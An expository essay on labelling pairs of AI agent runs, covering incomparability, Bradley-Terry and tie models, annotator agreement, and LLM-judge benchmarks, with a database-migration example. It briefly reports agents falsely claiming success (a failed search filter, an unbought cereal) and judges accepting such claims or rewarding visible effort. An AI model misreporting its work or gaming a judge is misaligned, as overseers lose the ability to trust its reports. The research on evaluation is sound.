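Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the main replies. One reply is that one run is better, or the two are equal, and the owner just doesn't know which. Chang answers with a choice between coffee and tea. A person who has tasted both can judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't beat the coffee. It is hard to see what fact they are missing. Chang's answer is less convincing for databases, where the owner usually is missing facts.

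Another reply is that "better" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that run A is better than run B. Chang thinks the two runs can still be compared. We could make run A worse in small steps, each in a single respect, until it is clearly worse than run B. If one such change can't make two comparable things incomparable, the original run A must be comparable with B too. She calls their relation *parity*, a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. Critics have disputed both this argument and the need for a fourth relation.

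A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute, but each view suggests a different response when a judge hesitates. If the judge doesn't know enough to rank the runs, the judge needs more facts. If the comparison is vague, someone needs to draw a line. If the runs are on a par, the form needs an option for that which is separate from "equal".

### How far a stated order of priorities goes

A practical objection is that the two agents, unlike people in different careers or artists making different works, had the same task, and its owner can say what matters most. Suppose the instructions rank the criteria: lose no data, then convert as many tables as possible, then use few steps. Annotators compare the runs on the first criterion and move to the next only if the runs tie. Under this rule, they choose Run A without hesitation, and they do the same for A+.

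This works well for the shop's pair, but a strict order gives absurd results in other cases. A run that restores the backup and then does nothing loses no data, so it ranks above a finished migration that lost one blank test record, and the owner would reject that ranking. Fixing the rule requires an exchange rate, such as how many lost notes equal one unconverted table, which the owner couldn't give.

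Developers can still assign numbers to outcomes that cannot be ranked. Wang describes how engineers of self-driving cars combine safety, comfort and progress in a weighted sum, and set the weights by trying them out in test scenarios. No one claims that the weights reflect a considered view of how to distribute risk. A weighted sum always produces a ranking, so developers can't use it to detect when two options cannot be ranked.

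A written rule is still worth having, because annotators who follow it give the same label for the same reason. Their labels show how the rule applies to each pair but aren't evidence of what the owner would prefer, so the rule needs testing on cases like the blank record before anyone trains an agent on the labels.

### What a forced choice does to the labels

Many rating forms accept only A or B as an answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that forcing a choice can make a fully rational person look less than rational. The Bradley-Terry model gives each outcome a single score, so a forced choice between two outcomes can also distort how they compare with others.

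Suppose many owners in the same position split evenly between A and B, and evenly between A+ and B, but 90% choose A+ over A. To match the first split, the model would have to give A and B equal scores, and to match the 90%, it would have to score A+ 2.2 points above A. It would then predict that 90% of owners choose A+ over B, when only half do. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best fit has 76% choosing A+ over A, 64% choosing A+ over B and 64% choosing B over A. The fitted model therefore predicts two preferences that the owners as a group don't have, and understates the one that 90% of them share.

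A judge that hesitates between two outcomes may not split its choices evenly, because it may fall back on something irrelevant, such as the order in which they are shown. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small language models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini changed its choice with the order in 20% of the readability pairs, and in 97% of those it picked the first text. It changed its choice in 27% of the essay pairs, and in almost all of those it picked the second. If a developer shows each pair only once, some of the labels will reflect the order but look like any other preference.

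Developers sometimes discard such pairs instead. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this wastes information, because a judge who can't choose has shown where the objectives conflict. Discarding these pairs would also leave the agent learning mostly from migrations in which finishing the work and protecting the data don't conflict.

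### A cycle of three runs

Conflicting criteria can also produce labels that form a cycle. In a third sibling, run D, the agent restores the backup, converts a third of the tables without comparing their contents, and stops after 5 steps. It happens to lose nothing.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | B (all tables) | A (nearly all) | D (a third) |
| Safety | A (no loss, checked) | D (no loss, unchecked) | B (notes gone) |
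| Cost | D (5 steps) | B (8 steps) | A (20 steps) |

Three annotators compare runs A, B and D, one on completeness, one on cost and one on safety. The annotators judging completeness and cost prefer B to A, those judging completeness and safety prefer A to D, and those judging safety and cost prefer D to B. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce this cycle. B would need a higher score than A, A a higher score than D, and D a higher score than B, so B's score would have to be higher than itself. If B beats A and A beats D, each by odds of 2 to 1, the model predicts that B will beat D by 4 to 1, with 80% of the votes, but B gets only a third. The best fit gives all three runs the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although each pair had a clear majority.

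A developer may never notice that annotators' preferences don't form a consistent ranking. If the annotators prefer B to A and A to D, and see no other pairs, the model fits their labels exactly and ranks B first and D last. Different pairs would have produced a different winner from the same annotators.

The owner's strict order of priorities removes this cycle. If safety means only how much data a run lost, A and D tie on safety, A wins on completeness, and both beat B. But a reasonable attempt to relax the strict order can bring cycles back, even when a single annotator follows the rule exactly. For example, the rule might be "If one run loses at least 100 more records than the other, choose the other; if not, choose the more complete run." Suppose three migrations lose 0, 60 and 120 records and convert 80%, 90% and 100% of the tables. The second beats the first, the third beats the second,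 and the first beats the third. A fixed limit that fails any run losing more than 100 records avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the other run in the pair.

### Cycles in model judges

Model judges rarely produce strict cycles if developers remove the effect of presentation order. Brocai and Becker counted a choice as a tie if it changed with the order of the texts, and found no strict cycles in the sets of three texts they examined. On summaries, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found cycles in at most 1.7% of the sets left after a similar filter. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports higher rates on long answers to questions: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

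A low average rate of inconsistent judgments can hide cases where a judge is often inconsistent. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1% of possible triples formed cycles, where a model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. But between a third and half of the articles had at least one cycle. On the worst article, one judge's choices formed cycles in 30.4% of triples, compared with 25% for random choices. Rankings designed to repair the cycles didn't consistently agree better with human rankings.

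Inconsistent ties are more common. In 3.6 to 29.3% of triples in Brocai and Becker's experiments, a judge saw no difference between texts 1 and 2 or between texts 2 and 3, but preferred one of texts 1 and 3 to the other. This is the same pattern as in the small-improvement test. Limited sensitivity is a good explanation here, because close pairs produced most of the changed choices. Brocai and Becker also argue that such inconsistency does little harm to an overall ranking. Gemma-3-4B kept its choice in only 22% of readability pairs when the order changed, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but the two models' rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' (0.68 and 0.69).

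Similar averaging helped in an older experiment by Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, they found inconsistent triples on 4 to 8% of instructions, but no strict cycles among 20 chat models after averaging over all instructions. A developer who trains on individual pairs doesn't get the full benefit of averaging.

None of these studies compared agent runs, and several covered a single quality such as readability. They are weak evidence about pairs like the shop's, where different criteria favor different outcomes.

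### Answers other than A or B

A form can offer more than two answers, each with a different meaning. One way to tell them apart is to ask what should happen to the label if run A improves slightly.

| Answer | Meaning for the shop | After a small improvement to run A |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | The databases are equally good | A should win |
| Both unacceptable | The shop can't open with either | Usually the same answer |
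| Abstain | The judge can't tell | The same answer until the judge learns more |
| Incomparable | Each is better in a way that matters, and neither wins overall | The same answer is possible |
| One label per criterion | A on safety, B on completeness and cost | Only the criterion that improved can change |

"Both unacceptable" is a verdict on each run rather than a comparison. If both runs leave a database in a bad state, one database may still be much easier to repair, so acceptability works better as a separate question. Ratings often lose these distinctions afterwards. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), a design for a public arena for computer-use agents, counts "both unacceptable" as a tie, which gives each side half a win, and excludes abstentions.

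Half a win each is an approximation. Two older extensions of the Bradley-Terry model give ties a probability of their own. Write d for A's score minus B's. The Rao-Kupper model requires a run to win by a margin t:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − t)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(d + t))

The remaining probability goes to a tie. The Davidson model instead gives each answer a weight, exp(d/2) for A, exp(−d/2) for B and a constant ν for a tie, and divides each weight by their sum. With t = 0.69 and ν = 1, both models predict a tie a third of the time when two runs have equal scores. If the scores differ by 2, Rao-Kupper predicts 15% ties and Davidson 24%, and if they differ by 4, Rao-Kupper predicts 3% and Davidson 12%. Davidson therefore suits judges who sometimes call a tie even when one run is clearly better.

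In both models, a tie is evidence that two scores are close. If annotators press "tie" because safety and completeness conflict, the model will give runs A and B nearly equal scores and predict that a sufficiently improved A would beat B.

Drago and colleagues avoid this by scoring each run separately on every criterion and adding "incomparable" as a fourth answer. This answer becomes more probable as the differences between the runs vary more from one criterion to another. Suppose run A is 4 points better on safety and 4 points worse on completeness. The differences add up to zero, just as they would for two identical runs. With plausible settings (α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5 in their notation), the model gives "incomparable" a 78% probability for this pair, while for two identical runs the most likely answer is "tie", at 48%.

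Allowing the answer "cannot be ranked" makes the model harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more criteria, no model that treats conflict between criteria the way they want can have a *convex* loss, meaning an error surface with a single valley. Training may therefore settle on a poor solution. The developer also has to know how many criteria there are.

Asking for one label per criterion is simpler and makes the criteria explicit. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) scores long agent runs separately on how the agent worked and what it produced, and reports that the detailed scores show trade-offs that an overall score hides. With separate labels, a shop owner who needs the notes and one who needs the new layout could use the same data. Each would still have to decide how much weight to give each criterion before choosing a database or training an agent.

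When the labels are combined, a run should win overall if it is better on one criterion and at least as good on every other. Pairs where neither run meets this standard should be left unranked. The philosopher Hedden shows that a principle requiring only "not worse" on the other criteria leads to cycles when "not worse" includes options that are on a par.

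## How accurately people and models judge long runs

A separate safety label helps only if the judge notices that the order notes are gone. In the shop's run B, the evidence is one dropped column among steps that otherwise went well, and real logs are often many times longer. Researchers have measured how often people agree about such logs and how often models judge them correctly. Most asked whether a single run succeeded, and only a few asked which of two runs was better.

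### How long people need

Annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human checks on model judges, spent about 20 minutes on each customer-service run and 30 on each data-analysis run. In *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 148 logs of agents that searched the web or fixed software. Marking a log took 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of checking brought the total to about two hours.

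Long desktop tasks take even longer to review. The screen recordings in *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) have a median length of 121 steps, and reviewers spent 3.15 hours on each one over three stages. Reviewing a pair of runs to that standard would take more than six hours.

Annotators probably get tired, but there is little evidence on how fatigue affects their judgments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected fatigue in people who had learned to judge short clips of a van by regret, but nobody appears to have measured whether annotators get worse towards the end of a long log or a working day. A developer could check by giving annotators the same run early in one session and late in another.

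### People agree more on success than on blame

People usually agree on whether a run completed its task. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of how computer-use agents recover from errors, graduate students marked each item of a checklist as passed or failed. A second student independently labelled 30% of the runs of three agents. The two students agreed on full completion in 89.2 to 98.6% of these runs, depending on the agent (kappa 0.77 to 0.88).

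Agreement is much lower on where a failed run went wrong. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) asked computer science students to find the step that caused each failure. Two students named the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their answers were more than 20 steps apart.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) suggests that this is because a judge can assess the end state without considering how the agent got there, but assessing the path may mean following hundreds of steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. This is a problem for labels based on regret, because judging an agent's decisions requires knowing which of them caused the damage. The shop's annotators could easily agree that run B lost data and still disagree about whether the mistake was choosing to patch or dropping the column without checking it.

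*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured how often graders agree when they compare pieces of work rather than judge one at a time. Experts from 44 occupations received a work request and two or more finished pieces of work, such as reports or sets of slides, without being told which came from a person and which from a model. Ranking the pieces took over an hour per comparison on average. Two experts who made the same choice counted as full agreement, opposite choices as none, and a tie against a win as half. By this measure, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

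If the experts had never called a tie and had picked each side equally often, 71% would correspond to a kappa of only 0.42. They also saw finished work and no logs, so they didn't have to do the hardest part of comparing agent runs. On the other hand, they considered matters of taste such as layout, which would matter little for a database. Agreement depends on the pairs as well as the judges. It was highest when the model was weak, because its work was then easier to tell apart from the human's.

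### Building pairs with a clear answer

*Aligning Agents via Planning* introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark that measures agreement on pairs of whole runs. Its 1,171 pairs come from four kinds of situation: the agent should refuse a harmful request, has no suitable tool, must carry out a complex plan, or must recover from an error.

About 70% of the runs are natural attempts by various models. In another 8%, a program inserted a fault, such as a wrong budget figure or a repeat of a call that had already failed. The remaining 22% are mostly near misses, in which a model changed a little of the agent's text in a high-scoring run but left the recorded tool calls and results the same. The change might make the agent ignore an updated requirement, for example.

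The developers wanted both easy and hard pairs. In a hard pair, the median scores from the panel of model judges differ by one point on the five-point scale, and in an easy pair by at least two. They also matched the runs roughly by length, so that a judge couldn't do well by always preferring the longer or shorter run. In the hardest planning group, for example, preferred runs average 6,523 tokens and rejected runs 6,554. The matching worked less well for harmful requests, where rejected runs are almost twice as long as preferred ones.

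Two people then independently compared the runs in 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.86 for harmful requests, 0.81 for missing tools, 0.75 for error recovery and 0.71 for complex plans. All four are far above the agreement between experts in GDPval, which is roughly equivalent to a kappa of 0.42.

### What filtering does to agreement

Part of that gap probably comes from pairs the annotators never saw. Plan-RewardBench used another model to review cases where the panel's scores were far apart or tied, or where its members disagreed about a serious fault. The benchmark excluded cases that were still ambiguous after this review, as well as any pair for which a direct comparison did not confirm the scores.

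Leaving out unclear pairs can raise agreement substantially even when the annotators are no better at judging. Suppose two annotators agree on 95% of 70 clear pairs but on only half of 30 unclear ones, as they would by chance. Their overall agreement is 81.5%, which gives a kappa of 0.63 if each side wins equally often. Without the unclear pairs, agreement rises to 95% and kappa to 0.90.

In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the decisive error in each of 110 software engineering runs. In 24 of these, all three chose different steps. The released benchmark contains only the other 86 runs, with a kappa of 0.674 (in a version of the measure for more than two annotators). Because each run has so many steps to choose from, chance agreement is small and kappa is close to plain agreement. Including the 24 excluded runs would therefore lower kappa to roughly 0.674 × 86/110, or 0.53.

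Agreement can also look high because annotators start from the same draft. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed labels with supporting evidence, then two people read each failed run and settled the labels. Their kappas ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. The shared draft may account for some of that agreement, since a mistake both people missed would count as agreement. The checkers in TRAIL also started from existing labels. They changed 5 to 6% of the marked-up steps, which Deshpande and colleagues interpret as high agreement, but two people working from scratch might have differed more often.

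Filtering is reasonable when the aim is to test models, because a test needs right answers. But a developer who samples two natural runs of the same task can't expect a kappa of 0.71 to 0.86. The shop's pair might have been filtered out, since a panel could easily have disagreed about whether finished work or intact data mattered more.

### How models do on these pairs

Even on the filtered pairs, the best model judge, Qwen-Plus, chose the preferred run only 69.96% of the time, averaged over seven groups of pairs. Guessing would score 50%. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. A reward model with 70 billion parameters, which scores each run alone, came close at 69.21%.

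No judge was best at everything. GPT-5 scored 84.8% on harmful requests but 45.8% on the hardest planning pairs, which is indistinguishable from guessing because there are only 73 of those pairs. Model judges also supplied the labels, so some apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. The judges included DeepSeek-V3.2 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and stronger models have appeared since.

An accuracy near 70% is still useful for picking among attempts. On a separate tool-use benchmark, judges were asked to pick the best of four attempts. A random choice scored 49.3, and a perfect one would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, about halfway between the two, while the weakest judge did no better than chance.

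Accuracy stayed fairly steady for inputs below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. It fell more steeply for judges that read both runs together than for reward models that read one at a time, probably because the second run doubles the text.

However, the far end of that curve is based on little data. The longest single run has 29,622 tokens and the average is below 7,000 in every group, so only a few pairs can exceed 32,000. The comparison also reverses when length is measured in conversation turns instead of tokens. Between runs of 16 to 20 turns and runs of more than 30, model judges' accuracy fell from 71.8% to 65.8%, while single-run reward models' accuracy fell from 64.8% to 52.0%. Long runs are clearly harder for both, but it is less clear which loses more accuracy.

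Other studies also find that models judge long runs less accurately. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) has models grade every step of a run. On the longest quarter of runs, their accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points for single steps and by 11 to 22 points for finding the first error.

The logs in TRAIL are longer still, averaging about 290,000 tokens for web research and 620,000 for software tasks. The best model in that study, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly located and classified only 18% of the errors in web research and 5% of those in software. Several models could not process the software logs. The models date from the first half of 2025, and finding every error is much harder than choosing the better of two runs.

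### From web tasks to long recordings

AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025) is the usual baseline for judging single runs. Experts labelled 1,302 runs by web agents, and the researchers compared those labels with the verdicts of 12 model judges. They mainly reported *precision*, the share of runs approved by a judge that had succeeded. No judge exceeded 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge approved were failures.

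The benchmarks' own automatic checks had a precision of 83.8%, but they marked only 55.9% of the successful runs as successes. One check rejected a correct answer because the agent had written a full sentence instead of just the name of a national park. The judges used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

For AgentHorizon, Lù and colleagues produced failures that look like successes. Professional annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each instruction. A recording should count as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other, even though the work in it is competent. In one case, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, and the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then recolouring and exporting it as requested.

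Reviewers found it difficult to confirm successes. They dropped 327 of the 850 recordings paired with their original instructions because they could not resolve their doubts, even though a professional had tried to do exactly what each instruction said. They kept all 850 swapped pairs. The researchers did not measure agreement between independent annotators, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' scores.

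The main test uses 528 recordings that three open models often misjudged. Its score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of valid recordings that a judge accepts and the share of swapped ones that it rejects. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The table shows some of the results in per cent. Judges "with tools" could search the log and open screenshots, while the others received the whole recording at once.

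| Judge | Valid recordings accepted | Swapped recordings rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 71.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools | 65.6 | 89.7 | 77.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, whole recording | 93.8 | 61.5 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 76.7 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B with tools | 75.3 | 65.4 | 70.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, whole recording | 95.2 | 43.9 | 69.5 |
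| GPT-5.5, whole recording | 56.4 | 80.7 | 68.6 |

On the easier recordings, GPT-5.5 with tools scored 92.6% and the best judge scored 96.0%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, so current judges can probably score higher.

Models with similar averages can make opposite errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools and Qwen 3.6 27B without them score almost the same, but Gemini rejects a third of the valid work, while Qwen accepts more than a third of the mismatches. A developer who trains on approved runs should worry more about accepted mismatches.

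A judge's precision depends on how common success is. On the hard recordings, where 43% of runs are successes, the figures for GPT-5.5 with tools imply a precision of 84%. If only one run in five were a success, the same judge's precision would be 64%. The 70% ceiling in AgentRewardBench and the 80.9% in AgentHorizon therefore can't be compared directly to measure progress.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) used 931 phone runs with expert labels to test which measure of judge quality matters in practice. Judges with higher accuracy or balanced accuracy ranked agents more faithfully, but higher precision was not associated with better rankings. When the researchers trained agents with different judges, the more accurate judges produced better agents.

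### Letting the judge look for itself

In AgentHorizon, tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 12 points and lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's by 7. GPT-5.5 opened only about 12 screenshots per recording on average, at a cost of about 40 cents, so it gained from choosing what to look at. The software around the model also differed between the conditions with and without tools, so it is hard to say what caused the change.

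These judges could search the recording but not the computer on which the work happened. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) let judges inspect the result itself. For tasks with files, databases and office documents, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the recorded final state, which the judge could then examine. In another group of tasks, the judge could check the agent's answers on the web. The benchmark has 516 runs. Successful runs are usually shorter, so the researchers included long successes and short failures in the office tasks to keep judges from relying on length.

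The scores below are F1, which combines precision with the share of successes that the judge recognises. With access, GPT-5-mini rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, scored 75.1 from the record alone, which was higher than GPT-5-mini's score with access. Setting GPT-5-mini to reason more helped at first, but the highest setting did worse than the middle one.

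The gains were large for presentations (31 and 25 points) but small for PostgreSQL databases (2 and 6 points). With access, GPT-5-mini scored only 67.3 on the database runs, and a judge that approved every run would score 67 if half of them were successes.

For the shop, a judge with access to the database could confirm with one query that the order notes are missing. But it would have to check that column unprompted, because neither the tests nor the closing message mentions it. The AJ-Bench results suggest that current judges often don't use their access well.

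### Mistakes that judges repeat

Plan-RewardBench reviews its judges' errors and identifies several patterns, including a preference for visible effort. When a question needed no tools, judges often marked down a direct answer and favoured an agent that made unnecessary calls. To test for a related bias, *BabelJudge* (2026) proposes padding a correct run with steps that add nothing and counting how often the judge prefers the padded version.

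Judges also miss violations that come late. When an agent was helpful for many turns and then complied with a harmful request, judges tended to give the good turns more weight than the bad one. AgentProcessBench describes a similar weakness for small factual errors and policy breaches, which are harder to notice in long texts.

Third, when the user changed a request partway through, weak judges still rewarded the agent for completing the original plan. AgentHorizon shows that a judge can tell little without the exact request. When the researchers withheld it, Qwen 3.6 27B approved 98.9% of the recordings, whether or not they matched what the user had asked for.

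After an error, some agents repeat the same failed call without changing anything, and judges often credited this as an attempt to recover. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and treat useful repetition as pointless. According to AgentProcessBench, they have trouble distinguishing reasonable exploration and necessary exhaustive searches from redundant attempts.

AgentRewardBench also reports that judges tend to believe the agent's claims. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim in its reasoning. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only added it to the shopping cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

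Judges are particularly weak at identifying side effects. In AgentHorizon, they had to say what kind of mistake a swapped recording contained. GPT-5.5 with tools identified 78% of the failures to achieve the main goal, but only 24% of the cases where the goal was met with an unwanted side effect. No other judge in that comparison exceeded 13% on side effects. These figures understate how often judges detected that something was wrong, because a judge that rejected a recording for the wrong reason got no credit. Still, Claude Opus 4.7 approved a recording in which a project update also went to an all-staff channel that the instruction had not mentioned.

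Some judges are too strict. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a valid recording because it judged a copy of some code to be in the wrong folder. Model judges also agree with people more on some faults than on others. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of made-up content in industrial agents' runs, a model judge and human annotators agreed at least moderately on procedural and factual faults but only slightly on faulty references and logic.

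### When the two runs have little in common

None of these studies directly measured how such mistakes change as two runs drift apart, but how they arise gives some indication. Near misses like those in Plan-RewardBench are the easiest pairs to inspect. Most of the text is identical, so a judge can line up the two records and look at the few places where they differ. After the shop's fork, no step in one record corresponds to a step in the other, so the judge has to find the faults in each run separately.

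This should make late violations easier to miss. If run A had also patched the database but kept the order notes, the dropped column would stand out. In the actual pair, it is one of dozens of differences, most of them harmless.

The preference for visible effort should also grow, because runs that diverge usually differ in length, and nobody has matched them for length as the benchmark's developers did. In the shop's case, this preference would favour run A, with its 20 steps of careful work. The label might then be correct even though it was based on visible effort, and a reward model trained on many such labels could learn to score longer runs higher.

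Retries become harder to compare because each run has its own errors. A judge can see an agent fix a problem it caused, but avoiding that problem leaves nothing to see. Run B's agent fixed several errors as they came up, and a judge could credit it for that without asking whether restoring the backup would have prevented them.

Relying on the agents' own accounts is probably the most tempting shortcut, because two closing messages are short and easy to compare even when the work behind them isn't. In the shop example, this shortcut leads to choosing run B.

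Changed instructions are an exception. If the user changed the request before the fork, the same new instruction applies to both runs, and the judge can check each run against it however different they are. Judging gets harder only if the conversations also diverge, for example because one agent asked a question and received a new requirement in reply.

A developer can find out which of these mistakes a judge makes by planting faults in good runs. For the shop, the developer could take several migrations known to be good, remove one column from a copy of each, and pair each damaged copy first with its original and then with a good run that took a different route. If the judge finds the missing column in the first kind of pair but not in the second, it fails because the runs diverge.

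## Comparing side by side or scoring each run alone

When two database migrations take different routes, a judge comparing them side by side can overlook a missing column that it might notice by reading one migration at a time. The judge could also read a summary of each run, or look only at the two resulting databases. Each procedure gives the judge different evidence, so the same pair of runs can get different labels.

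### Both full records at once

The most direct way is to give the judge both records and ask which run was better. The judge can then check any detail of either run, if both records fit in the model's input. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports cases where they don't fit, especially when the input also includes a rubric and a reference answer. On Plan-RewardBench, accuracy also fell fastest as length increased for judges that read both runs together.

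Divergence makes comparison harder because the judge has to understand two long records that don't line up and compare them in one pass. *AgentLens* first has a model review each run alone on one dimension, such as tool use. A second judge then receives both records and both reviews, and is instructed to rely mainly on the reviews and open the records only to confirm details. This should handle divergence better, since each reviewer looks for faults in only one run. But if a reviewer misses the dropped column, the second judge will probably miss it too, because it is instructed not to redo the reviews.

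### Swapping the order

The order effect that Brocai and Becker found in small models also occurs in larger ones. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four models each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to choose one option each time. The models picked the same position both times on between 24% of pairs (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1).

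The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed, and accept the verdict only if the same run wins both times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a tie otherwise, and the judge in *ArenaRL* (2026) also scores runs in both orders. Suppose a judge chooses by position on 24% of pairs and picks the better run 90% of the time on the rest. If a developer asks once, in random order, the judge is right on 80% of pairs. If the developer asks twice, only 76% of pairs get a verdict, but 90% of those verdicts are right. If the judge instead chooses by position on 53% of pairs, asking once gives 69% accuracy, and asking twice gives a verdict on fewer than half of the pairs.

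A verdict that reverses when the two runs are shown in the opposite order should have its own code in the data, because it is not evidence that the runs are equally good. The study of summaries separates reversed verdicts from pairs judged "equal" in both orders and from pairs judged "equal" in only one.

*AgentLens* found that the order of the runs had little effect when it compared agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5. Averaged over many tasks, order shifted the scores by at most 0.03, while the difference between the agents was 0.37 to 0.51. But a judge that favours the first position on some tasks and the second on others would also show almost no shift in the average. A developer who trains on individual pairs should count how many pairs get the opposite verdict when the order is swapped.

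Swapping the order of the runs also can't reveal biases unrelated to order. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same runs by agents built on those two models, and picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge favoured the agent from its own model family, and in 5% each favoured the other's.

### One score for each run

A judge can instead read one run and grade it against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a description of what earns each grade. A program then subtracts one run's grade from the other's. The judge reads half as much at a time and doesn't need to repeat the comparison with the runs in the opposite order. Grading ten runs takes ten judgements, whereas comparing every pair takes 45.

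A judge who scores each run alone never sees the other, so divergence between the runs doesn't make either one harder to read, but it can make the rubric fit badly. For example, the criterion "checked the restored backup" applies to the shop's run A but not to run B, which never restored one.

A judge that scores each run alone can't use the other run as a point of reference, and it often gives both the same grade. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade chat answers from 0 to 100, and the model used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs, the two grades tied 59.8% of the time. When the same model saw both answers together and could call a tie, it did so on 3.9% of pairs. On the 3,662 pairs where the grades had tied but the reference scores differed, the side-by-side judge almost always chose a winner and was right 78.5%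 of the time.

*OpenDeepThink* (2026) reports a similar gap on 500 pairs of candidate solutions. Comparing the two solutions in each pair gave 86% accuracy, while grading each solution separately gave 59%, mainly because a judge that saw one solution at a time often failed to reject wrong ones.

The rubric also affects how much judges agree. For LH-Bench, Gupta and Chandwani had three models grade the way agents worked in 92 attempts to turn design files into web pages. The judges' average kappa, calculated with partial credit for close grades, was 0.46 with eight criteria written by a model and 0.60 with four written by experienced front-end engineers. The engineers chose events that a reader can find in the record, such as whether the agent created a file of colours and other design settings before building components. Their rubric also had half as many criteria, so their authorship may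 not explain the whole improvement. Even with their rubric, kappa ranged from 0.67 on whether the agent tested its build to 0.34 on how it organised the components.

Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. On individual runs, the models' grades barely agreed with a human expert's, with a kappa of 0.08 for the finished pages and 0.06 for the process. The expert compared finished pages, so the low agreement on process is less surprising. Averaged over all tasks, though, the models and the expert agreed on which of the three main agents was weakest. Grades like these may be good enough to rank agents, but they are a poor basis for labelling a single pair of runs.

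### Comparing condensed accounts

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used a system called *Behavior Judge* to choose among agent runs on desktop computers. Before comparing the runs, it turns each one into a short account. For every step, a model receives the action, a screenshot from before it and another taken three seconds after it, and describes what changed. If the action is a click or a drag, a program first marks the spot on the earlier screenshot and adds an enlarged crop from the later one. If an agent clicks "Save" and nothing happens, the account should record that, even if the agent treated the file as saved.

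Each run's account consists of the first screenshot, the list of facts and the last screenshot. A judge receives the accounts of all the runs and answers one multiple-choice question about which run best completed the request. Requiring the judge to cite the facts in its reasoning raised success rates by about one percentage point.

The researchers tested this on 361 OSWorld tasks, with ten runs per task by an agent using GPT-5 Mini.

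| How the final run was chosen | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Comparing facts about each step | 60.2% |
| Comparing captions of each screenshot | 56.8% |
| Comparing screenshots only | 56.0% |
| Comparing summaries of 3 to 6 sentences | 55.0% |
| Grading each run alone from 1 to 5 | 50.4% |
| No choice (average single run) | 49.8% |

Facts, which describe what an action changed, did 3.4 points (about 12 tasks) better than captions, which describe what is on the screen. Another of the paper's experiments compared the single multiple-choice question with a series of pairwise contests. With only two runs to choose from, these are nearly the same procedure, yet their success rates differed by about two points (64.7% and 62.8%). Chance may therefore explain much of the difference between facts and captions, and the advantage of facts is plausible but not certain. The screenshots-only judge was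 also at a disadvantage, because its input limit allowed only five screenshots per run.

Grading each run alone did barely better than picking a run at random. The researchers adapted WebJudge, an existing judge of web agents, to grade each run from 1 to 5. They broke ties for the top grade at random, and such ties are likely with ten runs and five grades. But WebJudge didn't read the same accounts as Behavior Judge, so the ten-point gap reflects both the different input and the lack of side-by-side comparison. A cleaner test would have a judge grade the condensed accounts one at a time.

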